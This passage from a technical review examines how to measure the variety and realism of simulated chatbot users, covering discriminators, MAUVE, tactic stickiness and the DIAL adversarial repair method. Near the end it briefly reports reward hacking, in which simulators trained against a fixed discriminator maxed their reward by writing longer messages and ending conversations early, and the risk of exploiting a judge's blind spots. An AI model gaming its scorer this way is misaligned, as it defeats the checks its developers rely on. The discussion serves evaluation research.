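A discriminator, as in a GAN, can also learn to tell real conversations from generated ones. The experimenter trains it on equal numbers of both, then measures its accuracy on conversations it was not trained on, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the *DIAL* study, the discriminator estimates after each user message whether the user is real. It uses the whole conversation up to that point, so it can pick up repeated phrases or strange changes of topic.

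With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best accuracy any discriminator can reach is

0.5 + ¼ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over everything that could appear in an example. For the tutor that never jokes, this is only 55 percent if each example is a single move. But suppose each example is a conversation with 20 tutor turns, drawn independently. About 88 percent of the human conversations contain a joke, so a discriminator that labels conversations with jokes as real and all others as generated would be right 94 percent of the time.

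An accuracy near 50 percent shows only that this discriminator found no useful difference in its input. It might have done better with more training data, a stronger underlying model or longer conversations. The result means even less if the model was trained to fool that same discriminator. Zhu and colleagues train their simulator against a discriminator, so they train a new discriminator on each new version of the simulator.

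People can act as discriminators too, but they usually judge one text or pair of texts at a time, so someone who reads a single lesson without jokes has no reason to suspect that the model never makes them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns that people also tend to confuse variety with quality. A test called HUSE addresses the first problem by combining human judgments with the probabilities the model gives to human text. Pillutla and colleagues note that it is unclear how to apply HUSE when sampling settings such as top-p reduce some of those probabilities to zero.

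When people or a judge model pick the more human-looking of two texts, one by a person and one by a model imitating people, the ideal result is for the model's text to be chosen 50 percent of the time. If judges choose it more often, say 70 percent of the time, they have found a consistent difference, perhaps that real users make typos and the model does not.

### When the measures disagree

A model that picks words at random from a dictionary would have near-perfect scores for distinct-n, entropy and Self-BLEU. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) observes that researchers rarely use diversity scores alone, because more variety can mean lower quality. MAUVE or a discriminator would normally detect the random words. But MAUVE could not distinguish a human text from a shuffled copy if it used averaged GloVe word embeddings, an older kind, because the average ignores word order.

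Rosmine's experiment had a milder result. In 17.4 percent of the human texts, at least three sentences in a row began with the same word. The fine-tuned model did this in 53.3 percent of its texts at temperature 0.7 and 16.3 percent at temperature 1, which is close to the human rate. But at temperature 1, 36 percent of the model's texts contained stray non-English characters, compared with 0.1 percent of the human texts.

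A model that recites its training transcripts could match real people on vocabulary, MAUVE score and discriminator accuracy, because it is repeating their words. To detect this, an experimenter has to search the output for long passages from the training data and test the model in new situations, where a recited reply often will not fit. If the model recites only one sentence, its ordinary BLEU score against the training data is perfect, but its Self-BLEU is also 1, which reveals the collapse.

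A simulated student can also use more varied wording than a real student while sounding like the tutor instead of a student. A real student might say "idk", "idk", "is it 12" and "ok", which is six words with a TTR of 0.83. A simulated student might say "could we compare the multiples of each denominator first", which is nine words with a TTR of 1.

Some measures of repetition can miss text that repeats itself. Pillutla and colleagues compared text sampled from GPT-2 with text made by always choosing the likeliest word, a method that tends to produce loops. Self-BLEU was nearly the same for both, at 0.02 and 0.03, while MAUVE was 0.88 for the sampled text and 0.02 for the other. Self-BLEU probably missed the difference because it compared different texts with one another, and a text can repeat itself without resembling the others.

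### Choosing measures for each kind of narrowing

No single score detects all four kinds of narrowing, but a suitable combination can detect each of them.

| Kind of narrowing | Variety measure | Check against human text |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a conversation | Distinct-n or Self-BLEU over one speaker's turns, at equal length | Discriminator that takes whole conversations |
| Sameness across replies to one context | Self-BLEU or Vendi Score over many samples from that context | Needs several human replies per context |
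| Sameness across speakers or situations | Self-BLEU or Vendi Score over one reply from each context | Discriminator that takes the history and the reply |
| Missing rare behaviour | None is reliable | Discriminator that takes whole conversations, then direct counts |

A discriminator's accuracy depends on what it is given as input. In the earlier example of tutors who adapt to confident and hesitant students, a model that treated all students alike matched the tutors' overall mix of moves, so a discriminator given one tutor move at a time could do no better than 50 percent. If it were also given the type of student, it could reach 60 percent.

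Repetition across replies to the same context is harder to check, because a discriminator that receives only one reply per context cannot detect whether the model would give the same reply every time.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to measure with general-purpose scores, as the joke-free tutor's MAUVE of 0.92 suggests. Image researchers use a score called recall, the share of real examples that lie close to a generated one, which should fall when a model leaves something out. But when Pillutla and colleagues tried it on text, recall was higher with top-p at 0.9 than with no truncation, even though truncation removes unlikely words. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes reverse perplexity, which is measured by training a new language model on the generated text and testing it on human text. Material missing from the generated text should raise the new model's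 perplexity, but losing a behaviour that makes up 1 percent of the human text will barely affect the average. To find out whether a model still jokes, an experimenter has to label the jokes and count them.

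## Measuring which behaviours are overused, repeated or missing

Before counting a behaviour such as joking, an experimenter has to decide what qualifies and how much text each label should cover. Gueorguieva and colleagues use ten conversational moves for emotional support, called tactics: advice, assistance, emotional expression, empowerment, information, paraphrasing, questioning, reappraisal (helping someone see a situation differently), self-disclosure and validation. In their first study, human raters marked the phrase that carried each tactic, so one sentence could contain several. Zhan and colleagues label whole sentences with the same ten tactics and count a turn as using a tactic if any of its sentences does, so longer turns usually contain more tactics.

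The choice of labels limits what the counts can show. If a model asks "How does that make you feel?" in every conversation, a scheme with one label for all questions records only that the model asks questions. Finer labels would show the repetition, but they are usually harder to apply consistently.

### How reliable the labels are

Labelling thousands of turns by hand is slow, so most researchers train or prompt a language model to do it. Zhan and colleagues had an annotator with a PhD background in psychology label 3,164 sentences, then used most of these to fine-tune a separate tagger for each tactic. They scored the taggers with F1, which combines precision (the share of a tagger's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). They averaged the F1 for detecting a tactic's presence with the F1 for detecting its absence.

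The average F1 over the ten tactics was 0.80. Questioning scored highest, at 0.94, because questions are easy to recognise from their form. Reappraisal, which depends more on the speaker's intent, scored 0.59. A tagger that never detects a rare tactic would still score just under 0.5 on this version of F1, so counts of reappraisal are weak evidence. The taggers may not be equally accurate on text from models, because all 360 test sentences came from human replies.

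Labelling errors distort the comparison most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose human tutors joke in 10 percent of their turns and a model never jokes. A tagger that finds 80 percent of real jokes and mislabels 5 percent of other turns as jokes would count jokes in 12.5 percent of the human turns and 5 percent of the model's. The model would appear to joke less often than the tutors, even though it never jokes.

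Rare behaviours are also the hardest to check. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 90 conversations between users and chatbots to test a language model's labels. For feedback to the chatbot, the two most common categories, no feedback and explicit praise, had F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.78. Each of the other categories had two or three mistakes, but the model used the label for explicit criticism only 15 times in all, so a few mistakes are a large share of that total.

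### Comparing how often people and models make each move

The simplest comparison is to subtract the human frequency of each move from the model's. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, for two of the imaginary tutors from earlier sections.

| Move | Human tutors | Model collapsed toward questions | Model that never jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 40 | 70 (+30) | 44 (+4) |
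| Hint | 30 | 20 (−10) | 33 (+3) |
| Praise | 20 | 8 (−12) | 22 (+2) |
| Joke | 10 | 2 (−8) | 0 (−10) |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

The last two rows summarise the differences in one number. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the share of a model's turns that would have to change for its frequencies to match the human ones. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, M:

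JS = ½ KL(human‖M) + ½ KL(model‖M).

M includes every move that humans or the model make, so the result is finite even if the model never makes a move that humans make. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions with no moves in common.

Both summaries rank the model that never jokes as the closer imitation, although it is the only one missing a move entirely. An experimenter looking for missing behaviour therefore needs the difference for each move, and preferably the ratio too. The collapsed model's drop in jokes is smaller than its drop in hints (8 points against 10), but it makes only a fifth as many jokes as people do, compared with two-thirds as many hints.

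A behaviour can also seem missing because the sample is small. If people do something in 1 percent of turns, a perfect imitator would have a 37 percent chance of never doing it in 100 independent turns, and a 5 percent chance in 300. Behaviour frequencies will also differ by chance between two samples of real people, so their JS divergence will be above zero. Comparing two human samples shows how much of a model's divergence is sampling noise.

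In Zhan and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave advice heavily and also gave information in 63 to 80 percent of their turns. They asked questions in 25 to 34 percent, compared with 42 percent for human supporters. Gueorguieva and colleagues found questions in only 5.9 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's single replies to Reddit posts. A writer who expects no answer has less reason to ask, so frequencies from single replies are a poor baseline for conversations.

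### Repetition from one turn to the next

Zhan and colleagues measured stickiness, the chance that a tactic recurs in the speaker's next turn, because frequencies do not show whether a speaker keeps repeating the same tactic. One of their human conversations is about burnout after a promotion. The supporter asks a question in each of the first five turns. The second turn also contains a reappraisal, and the fourth also paraphrases and validates the other person's feelings. Questioning recurs at all four opportunities, so its stickiness is 1. The other three tactics appear only once each, so their stickiness is 0. The supporter's stickiness is 0.25 when averaged over the four tactics, and 0.57 when averaged over the seven uses that could have recurred. Figures for people and models are comparable only if both use the same kind of average.

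GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had stickiness scores of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters. These models are ordinary assistants that were not trained on the supporters' transcripts. The result shows that stickiness can detect a difference between people and models, but not that SFT on transcripts causes one.

Zhan and colleagues describe the repetition as invisible to standard similarity metrics, which is true of BERTScore but not of word overlap. BERTScore compares the meanings of words using embeddings, and consecutive turns scored 0.87 for people and 0.86 for the models. The overlap in two-word sequences was 0.02 for people and 0.09 to 0.12 for the models, so counting shared word pairs would also have revealed that the models repeated themselves more, though not which moves they repeated.

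The models' stickiness may not come entirely from a tendency to repeat the last move, because a tactic that is used often will also recur by chance. If a model gave advice in 80 percent of turns, regardless of what it did in the previous turn, advice would have a stickiness of 0.8. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability of each tactic when it was absent from the previous turn. If turns were independent, the two probabilities would be equal. They were fairly close for people and far apart for the models, so the models' high use of advice and information cannot explain all of their repetition.

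Even this control does not prove that one turn influences the next. Suppose a model gives advice in 90 percent of turns in half its conversations and 50 percent in the other half, because some users ask for advice and others want to talk. If it chooses each turn independently within a conversation, the probability of advice is still 0.76 after a turn with advice and 0.57 after a turn without. The models may have faced a wider range of requests than the people did, because the models' conversations came from two collections of real chats and the people's came from one benchmark of 50 conversations. Shuffling the turns within each conversation and recalculating stickiness would test whether turns influence each other, because any stickiness that remained could not depend on their order.

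Another part of the same paper largely removes the problem of using different conversations. Zhan and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models write new replies at every supporter turn in the 50 human conversations. They also trained versions of these models with various rewards, including one for using many tactics in each reply. There are ten tactics, so dividing the number of tactics per turn by ten gives the average frequency of a tactic, which is roughly the lowest stickiness one would expect by chance.

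| Who writes the supporter's turns | Words per turn | Tactics per turn | Frequency of average tactic | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 20.6 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.0 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for using many tactics | 196.9 | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The untrained models were about twice as sticky as people in the same conversations, so differences in subject matter do not explain the gap. But they also wrote more than three times as many words and used more than twice as many tactics per turn. Stickiness exceeds the average tactic's frequency by 0.07 for people and by 0.06 and 0.10 for the two models, so by this rough calculation, nearly all of the gap comes from the models using more tactics in each reply. The most extreme model, in the last row, uses almost every tactic in almost every turn,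 so it can hardly avoid repeating them.

The Qwen3 models wrote each reply as a continuation of the human supporter's earlier turns, so they could not develop a pattern of their own. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 continued from their own replies, which may explain why the control showed such strong dependence between their turns. There is therefore reasonable evidence of some real persistence in those models, but the figure of nearly double the human rate also reflects long replies and heavy use of a few tactics. A fairer comparison would match reply length and report how far stickiness exceeds chance.

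It is also unclear how much users mind stickiness. In 69 conversations with user ratings, people were less willing to use a stickier assistant again (a rank correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). Their ratings of success, engagement and the interaction as a whole also fell with stickiness, but not significantly. Zhan and colleagues ran eight such tests, and the one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

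### Behaviour missing from a simulator, and behaviour it invents

A fixed list of moves can miss behaviour that nobody thought to include. An alternative is to group conversations by similarity and look for groups that contain mostly real users or mostly simulated ones. Here, a simulator's precision is the share of its behaviour that real users also show, and its recall is the share of real users' behaviour that it also shows. The tutor that never jokes has perfect precision but 90 percent recall. A tutor that does everything people do, but spends 10 percent of its turns on a move no human makes, has perfect recall but 90 percent precision.

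In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 24 user simulators. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. For each one, they gave the user's goal to a simulator, which pursued it with a different chatbot. A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave context and reacted to answers, but left out the topic. As in MAUVE, an embedding model and a clustering algorithm then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

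Comparing descriptions of behaviour instead of the text itself changes the results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the JS divergence from real users was 0.06 with the raw conversations and 0.25 with the descriptions. Mehri and colleagues attribute the lower value to shared vocabulary and subject matter. To check the groups, they showed 15 annotators sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The annotators picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

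The paper reports forward and reverse KL instead of percentages for precision and recall. Forward KL rises when a simulator misses real behaviour, and reverse KL rises when it does things that real users rarely do. The table shows some of the results, and its first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Who plays the user | Forward KL, coding | Reverse KL, coding | JS, coding | JS, writing |
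|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from one another, and the gap on writing was larger. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues fine-tuned on real users' messages, came closest on writing. But its training data also came from WildChat and overlaps with the test conversations, so this result may overstate how closely it matches real users.

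Mehri and colleagues smooth the frequencies so that both KL divergences stay finite when a group is empty in one distribution. The published KL values are so low relative to the JS divergences that the smoothing must be strong, roughly equivalent to averaging each distribution with a uniform distribution over the 500 groups. The KL values can still rank simulators, but they greatly understate the penalty for leaving a behaviour out.

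For most simulators the two KL values are close, so missing and excess behaviour contribute about equally. UserLM-8b is an exception, with a higher reverse than forward KL on both tasks. Reverse KL rises when a model produces behaviour that humans don't show, as the theory that SFT errs toward too much variety would predict. It also rises when a model overuses a common behaviour, as with the tutor that only asks questions, so the difference between the two values cannot show which of these UserLM-8b does.

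The results for dialogue acts, which are labels such as informing, agreeing, rejecting and thanking, are similarly ambiguous. On coding, every simulator had a higher forward than reverse KL, which Mehri and colleagues take as a sign that simulators miss some of the variety in real users' acts. But comparing the two groups of real users gives the same pattern, with a forward KL of 0.63 and a reverse KL of 0.41, so at least part of the asymmetry must come from the method or the sample.

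The groups themselves are more informative about what goes wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, descriptions of groups made up mostly of real users included words such as "terse", "authoritative" and "transactional", while descriptions of groups made up mostly of simulated users mentioned friendliness, enthusiasm and thanks. Some terms in the simulated users' descriptions referred to "termination", probably because simulators end a conversation with a special signal that real users never type. Real and simulated users also talked to different chatbots, and people adapt to the chatbot they are using. Both differences probably inflate the measured gap.

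Mehri and colleagues then combined simulators by picking one of two at random for each conversation. On coding, a mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had a JS divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone. On writing, the figures were 0.459 and 0.466. Pairing gpt-oss-120b with UserLM-8b reduced the divergence from 0.343 to 0.309 on coding, but on writing the pair did worse than UserLM-8b alone. Mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with gemma-4-31B-it gave worse results on both tasks than gemma-4-31B-it alone.

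A half-and-half mixture of two simulators can never have a higher JS divergence than the average of the two, so the real gain is in beating the better one. That requires simulators with different faults. Such pairs are not easy to find because many of the simulators behave alike. The JS divergence between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30 percent of comparisons. Mixing also adds variety only across conversations, because the simulated user in any one conversation still has the habits of a single model.

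### Differences between situations and between people

A simulator can have the right overall mix of behaviours and still show them in the wrong places. Liu and colleagues test for this with realsim, a framework that compares real and simulated users on eight dimensions: what they ask for, how they give feedback, the emotions they express, what they reveal about themselves, what they know, how much they write, their style, and their errors. The real data are about 1,000 conversations in 16 domains, such as job applications, mental health and songwriting.

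Prompted simulators were easier to deal with than real people. They wrote more, praised the chatbot more often, volunteered more information and usually made fewer errors. UserLM was closer to real users on most dimensions. For feedback, its total variation distance from real users was 6.7 percent, compared with 25 to 45 percent for the prompted models. The comparison again favours UserLM, because some of the conversations came from the same source as its training data.

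UserLM's wording, however, was much less varied than real users'. On a measure of lexical diversity designed to be less sensitive to length than the type-token ratio, UserLM scored 21.4 and real users 59.0, while prompted models scored between 112 and 153. Liu and colleagues had already followed the UserLM developers' advice to reject any message that exactly repeated an earlier one or fell outside a range of 3 to 25 words. A model can therefore match people's behaviour fairly well while using a much narrower vocabulary. The prompted models used a more varied vocabulary than people but behaved less realistically.

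UserLM also failed to match how real users' emotions vary with the situation. Its overall mix of emotions was only 3 percentage points from the real one, but across the 16 domains, the correlation between real and simulated emotion frequencies averaged 0.47, lower than for any of the six prompted simulators. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce this pattern. Its requests varied much more realistically between domains, with an average correlation of 0.92.

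Differences between individuals are harder to test, because transcripts seldom contain much from the same person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 people who had described themselves and rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences, and ranked the same four chatbots.

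As a group, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the real users did. The chatbots' estimated popularity in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98 or more, though this was based on only four chatbots. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was 0.22 when GPT-4o judged the person's own conversations and 0.11 when GPT-4o held its own conversations first. The simulated and real person therefore agreed on 61 and 56 percent of pairs respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants' own ratings agreed with their own rankings on about 78 percent of pairs.

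Kirk and colleagues also found that the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones and talked about different topics. Simulated users who are nearly identical can still match the group's average. If most people prefer one chatbot and every simulated user does too, the simulation gets the group's favourite right but leaves out everyone who prefers another. GPT-4o was only prompted to play the real users, so the experiment does not show what SFT on their conversations would do. It does show that matching a group's average is weak evidence about the variety within the group.

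### Which people form the baseline

In Gueorguieva and colleagues' two studies, tactic use by the hired writers and the Reddit users correlated at only 0.37, but the studies also differed in method. Human raters labelled the tactics in the first study and a language model did so in the second. The Reddit sample included only replies that were at least 100 words long and the top-rated response to their post, which excludes most of what people write there.

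The change in labelling method probably explains little of the difference, because the labelling changed for the models too, and their tactics still correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 between studies. But each correlation is calculated from only ten tactics. If we treat these as a random sample of possible tactics, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The studies give good reason to think that groups of people differ in their use of tactics, but only a rough idea of how much.

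Reddit users' replies also varied more than GPT-4o's. The number of different tactics per reply had a standard deviation of 1.89 for Reddit users and 0.99 for GPT-4o. For word count, the standard deviations were 98.8 and 8.0, but this comparison is unfair because the models were told to stay within 150 words and the people had no limit.

The human baseline is also not always a good standard of quality. On a five-point empathy scale, a judge model gave the human supporters in Zhan and colleagues' benchmark an average of 2.90, compared with 3.60 and 3.75 for the untrained Qwen3 models. The human supporters also dismissed the other person's feelings more often than the models did. A model that matched these supporters exactly would therefore give worse support than the untrained models, by that judge's standards.

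The difference between two human groups can serve as a baseline for judging the difference between people and a model, but its size depends on which groups are compared. Mehri and colleagues compared WildChat users with other WildChat users, who probably include many software developers, and found JS divergences of only 0.02 to 0.03. This baseline suits a simulator meant to reproduce WildChat's users, but it is too strict for one meant to represent chatbot users in general, since two human groups recruited in different places might differ by much more.

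## A study of simulated chatbot users trained on real conversations

Slingshot AI, which runs a mental-health chatbot called Ash, needed a simulator that behaved like Ash's users because many of a chatbot's faults become visible only through the user's reaction. Zhu and colleagues, for example, count an invented memory as a fault only if the user objects to it, and a circular conversation only if the user shows frustration. A simulated user who agreed with everything would hide both faults. In *DIAL*, which first appeared in December 2025 and was later revised, the team trained a simulator on real sessions and found that its wording became less varied once they had added enough data. They called this mode collapse and built a method to repair it.

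The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on between 10,000 and 160,000 sessions, making a single pass through the data each time. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. The input included the conversation so far, the user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions, and a summary of the session to be simulated. Because that last summary specifies what the user will talk about, much of the variety between simulated sessions comes from the real ones. The experiment therefore mainly tests variety within a session.

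Each simulator produced 2,000 sessions, two for each of 1,000 real contexts, with 14 chatbots taking Ash's role. The table gives averages per session. Word entropy is in bits here (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

| Who writes the user's turns | Word entropy | TTR | D-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 6.53 | 0.499 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 7.12 | 0.408 | 0.837 |
| Kimi-K2, prompted | 7.65 | 0.416 | 0.851 |
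| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 7.02 | 0.268 | 0.651 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 sessions | 6.14 | 0.406 | 0.756 |
| Fine-tuned on 20,000 | 6.23 | 0.422 | 0.782 |
| Fine-tuned on 40,000 | 6.14 | 0.430 | 0.782 |
| Fine-tuned on 80,000 | 6.15 | 0.409 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 | 6.18 | 0.382 | 0.728 |

Both ratios rose as the training data grew to 40,000 sessions, then fell at each of the next two doublings, and at 160,000 they were lower than at 10,000. Zhu and colleagues think that continued training led the model to favor common patterns over rarer ones. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the change, though two falls in a row make pure chance less likely. The D-2 for real users also changed, from 0.861 in the first version of the paper to 0.872 in a later one, a difference about a fifth the size of the simulated users' drop between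 40,000 and 160,000 sessions.

### Whether this is mode collapse

The fine-tuned simulators used less varied wording than real users, scoring lower on all three measures. A difference in session length could not have caused this, because longer sessions lower TTR and D-2 but raise entropy.

The drop after 40,000 sessions is harder to interpret. The two ratios fell while entropy rose slightly, from 6.14 to 6.18, as would happen if sessions got longer. Vocabulary in English text grows roughly as text length raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, TTR would fall from 0.430 to 0.382 if sessions became 27 to 48 percent longer, even if the simulator chose its words in the same way. Zhu and colleagues mention that their simulators differ markedly in verbosity. They corrected for length when they measured how closely users matched the chatbot's use of small words such as pronouns and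 articles, but they did not correct TTR or D-2.

The rise in entropy doesn't rule out repetition either. A user who said everything in a session twice would halve the TTR and leave the entropy unchanged. Recalculating the ratios on the first 300 words of each session would help separate the two explanations, and at least three-quarters of the real sessions are long enough for that.

MAUVE improved over the same range, from 0.919 at 40,000 sessions to 0.944 at 160,000. This is evidence against a broad collapse, because MAUVE should have fallen if a few common messages had replaced many others. But the researchers calculated it on individual messages pooled from all sessions. If every simulated user kept repeating a different phrase, the pool could still look much like the human one. MAUVE also detects rare behaviour poorly, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the simulator kept unusual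 behaviour.

Two of the prompted models, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2, came closer to real users on D-2 than any fine-tuned model in the table, but no prompted model had a MAUVE above 0.158. The researchers also used GPT-5-nano to label what users did in each message. Prompted GPT-4o was almost never aggressive toward the chatbot, and all the prompted models disagreed with the chatbot less often than Ash's real users did. The prompted models also agreed with the chatbot and committed to healthy changes more often than real users. The fine-tuned simulators came close to the real rates for these behaviors.

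SFT therefore brought back difficult behaviour that prompting had left out, but the wording within each session stayed narrower than in real ones. Calling this "mode collapse" would suggest a loss of whole kinds of reply, which Zhu and colleagues did not measure. Some of the narrowness may also predate SFT, because the starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had already gone through preference training and its prompted D-2 was only 0.651. That would explain why the simulators never reached the human level, but not why they moved away from it again after 40,000 sessions. The study did not include a run from the base model, which would have helped test this explanation.

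### The test on public data

Outside researchers cannot repeat the main experiment because Slingshot AI cannot share the sessions, which contain sensitive mental-health conversations. Six of the seven authors work for the company. Both facts make their test on the public MultiWOZ dialogues more useful.

On MultiWOZ, Zhu and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch made the simulator repeat identical sentences. This failure is more obvious than the one with Ash's users, and a length difference alone would not cause such repetition.

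However, the two results may have different causes. A second epoch shows the model the same human replies again, so it can lower its training loss by memorising them. In the experiment with Ash's users, the model made only one pass through the data, so the narrowing came with new sessions. The MultiWOZ result therefore supports the claim that SFT on dialogues can produce a repetitive simulator, but does not confirm that adding new data makes the repetition worse.

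### How the repair works

DIAL (Direct Iterative Adversarial Learning) trains the simulator against a discriminator, as in a GAN. Li, Monroe and colleagues had already applied this idea to dialogue in their 2017 paper *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for replies that a discriminator classified as human. Zhu and colleagues describe that kind of training as unstable and replace the reinforcement learning with DPO.

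Each round begins with the current simulator generating a set of sessions. The discriminator, a smaller Llama model, learns to distinguish these from real ones and estimates the probability p that the user is real after each message. The reward for message t is the change in the log-odds of that estimate:

reward = ln[p_t / (1 − p_t)] − ln[p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1})].

Suppose the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when a simulated user repeats an earlier phrase. The log-odds fall from 0 to −1.39, so that message has a reward of −1.39. If the next message raises the estimate to 0.4, its reward is 0.98. The rewards add up to the total change in log-odds over the session, which lets the researchers find the messages that revealed that the user was simulated. Log-odds give more weight to changes near certainty. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 has a reward of 2.40, compared with only 0.36 for a rise from 0.50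 to 0.59.

The researchers then take the messages with the highest and lowest rewards and have the simulator write eight alternatives at each of those points. The discriminator scores the alternatives, and the best and worst form a pair. They keep the pair only if the best has a positive reward and the worst a negative one. DPO trains the simulator on these pairs by minimising

−ln σ(β × [ln(new(best) / old(best)) − ln(new(worst) / old(worst))]),

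where new and old are the probabilities of a message under the updated and previous simulators, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the simulator to its previous version. The loss falls as the better message gains probability relative to the worse one. The next round starts with a new discriminator, trained only on sessions from the updated simulator.

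A short calculation shows why this should restore variety. If the discriminator is perfect and half its training sessions are real, Bayes' rule makes its odds equal to the probability of the session among humans divided by its probability under the simulator. The chatbot's replies cancel out if the same chatbot talks to both, which leaves

reward = ln[human(message) / simulator(message)].

The tutor from earlier sections had collapsed toward questions, and its moves were 70 percent questions, 20 percent hints, 8 percent praise and 2 percent jokes. A question has a reward of ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56, and a joke has a reward of ln(0.1/0.02) = 1.61. Multiplying each move's probability by e raised to its reward gives 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which is the human mixture. In theory, preference training reaches this result when β is 1 and the preferences follow the rewards in the right proportions.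 Zhu and colleagues set β to 1.

In practice, the preferences do not follow those proportions. The researchers keep only the extremes of eight samples, which can push the simulator too far, and they filter the pairs partly to limit this. The method also depends on the simulator producing the missing behaviour. A joke with a probability of 2 percent appears at least once in eight samples only 15 percent of the time. If its probability were zero, DPO would have no example to reinforce.

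### What the repair changed

Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds, starting from the simulator trained on 160,000 sessions. They also tested whether people could tell which of two sessions was real and which was simulated. If the imitation were perfect, people would be wrong half the time.

| Who writes the user's turns | Word entropy | TTR | D-2 | People fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 6.18 | 0.382 | 0.728 | 33% |
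| After one repair round | 6.38 | 0.471 | 0.839 | 36% |
| After two rounds | 6.52 | 0.439 | 0.821 | 44% |
| After three rounds | 6.51 | 0.461 | 0.841 | 45% |
| Real users | 6.53 | 0.499 | 0.872 | |

The first round closed about three-quarters of the gap in D-2, and the next two added almost nothing. Entropy and TTR both rose, so a change in session length alone cannot explain the improvement. Each round took about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 55 for the original fine-tuning. But TTR and D-2 remained below the human level, and TTR was lower after three rounds than after one.

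The repair hardly changed what the simulated users did. The researchers used a loss to measure how well the simulator's actions matched real ones, with lower being better. The loss was 0.1884 for prompted Llama, 0.1388 after SFT and 0.1382 after three rounds of the repair. Most of the improvement in behaviour therefore came from SFT, and the repair mainly improved the wording.

The human test agrees with the word measures, but it is small. Four members of the research team each judged 25 pairs per simulator, with two minutes for each pair, and learned the right answer afterwards. The third-round simulator fooled each of them more often than the SFT simulator did. If the 100 judgments per simulator are treated as independent, the difference between 33 and 45 percent has a p-value of about 0.08. The full ranking of the four simulators is even less certain, because the researchers recovered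 it in only 19.5 percent of resampled datasets. Team members may know the simulator's patterns better than outsiders do, which would make them harder to fool, but an independent panel would have been more convincing.

The researchers report that the discriminators' accuracy fell from near-perfect to near-random over the three rounds. Accuracy also depended heavily on how much of the session a discriminator had seen. For two versions of the simulator, it was about 53 percent after the first user message but 87 and 90 percent after the twenty-fifth.

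Retraining the discriminator each round matters for this measure because an old discriminator can make a new simulator look far more realistic than it is. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated users for shopping chatbots, tested discriminators on kinds of simulator they had not been trained on. A discriminator trained on prompted simulators classified only 4 percent of the conversations from fine-tuned simulators as synthetic, while one trained on fine-tuned simulators was 97.8 percent accurate on the prompted ones.

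Zhu and colleagues argue that their method naturally prevents reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes reward hacking in simulators trained on public chats against a fixed discriminator. Within 75 training steps, the simulators reached the maximum reward by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations.

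DIAL should be less exposed to this because it collects a fixed set of pairs in each round and then trains a new discriminator. But every pair still reflects the current discriminator's mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that its rewards track realism. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) raises the same concern about using a large language model as a judge, since a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. The recovery in D-2 is somewhat reassuring because the discriminator did not calculate that score, though a discriminator that detects repeated phrases would probably improve it.

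### Predicting a chatbot's failures

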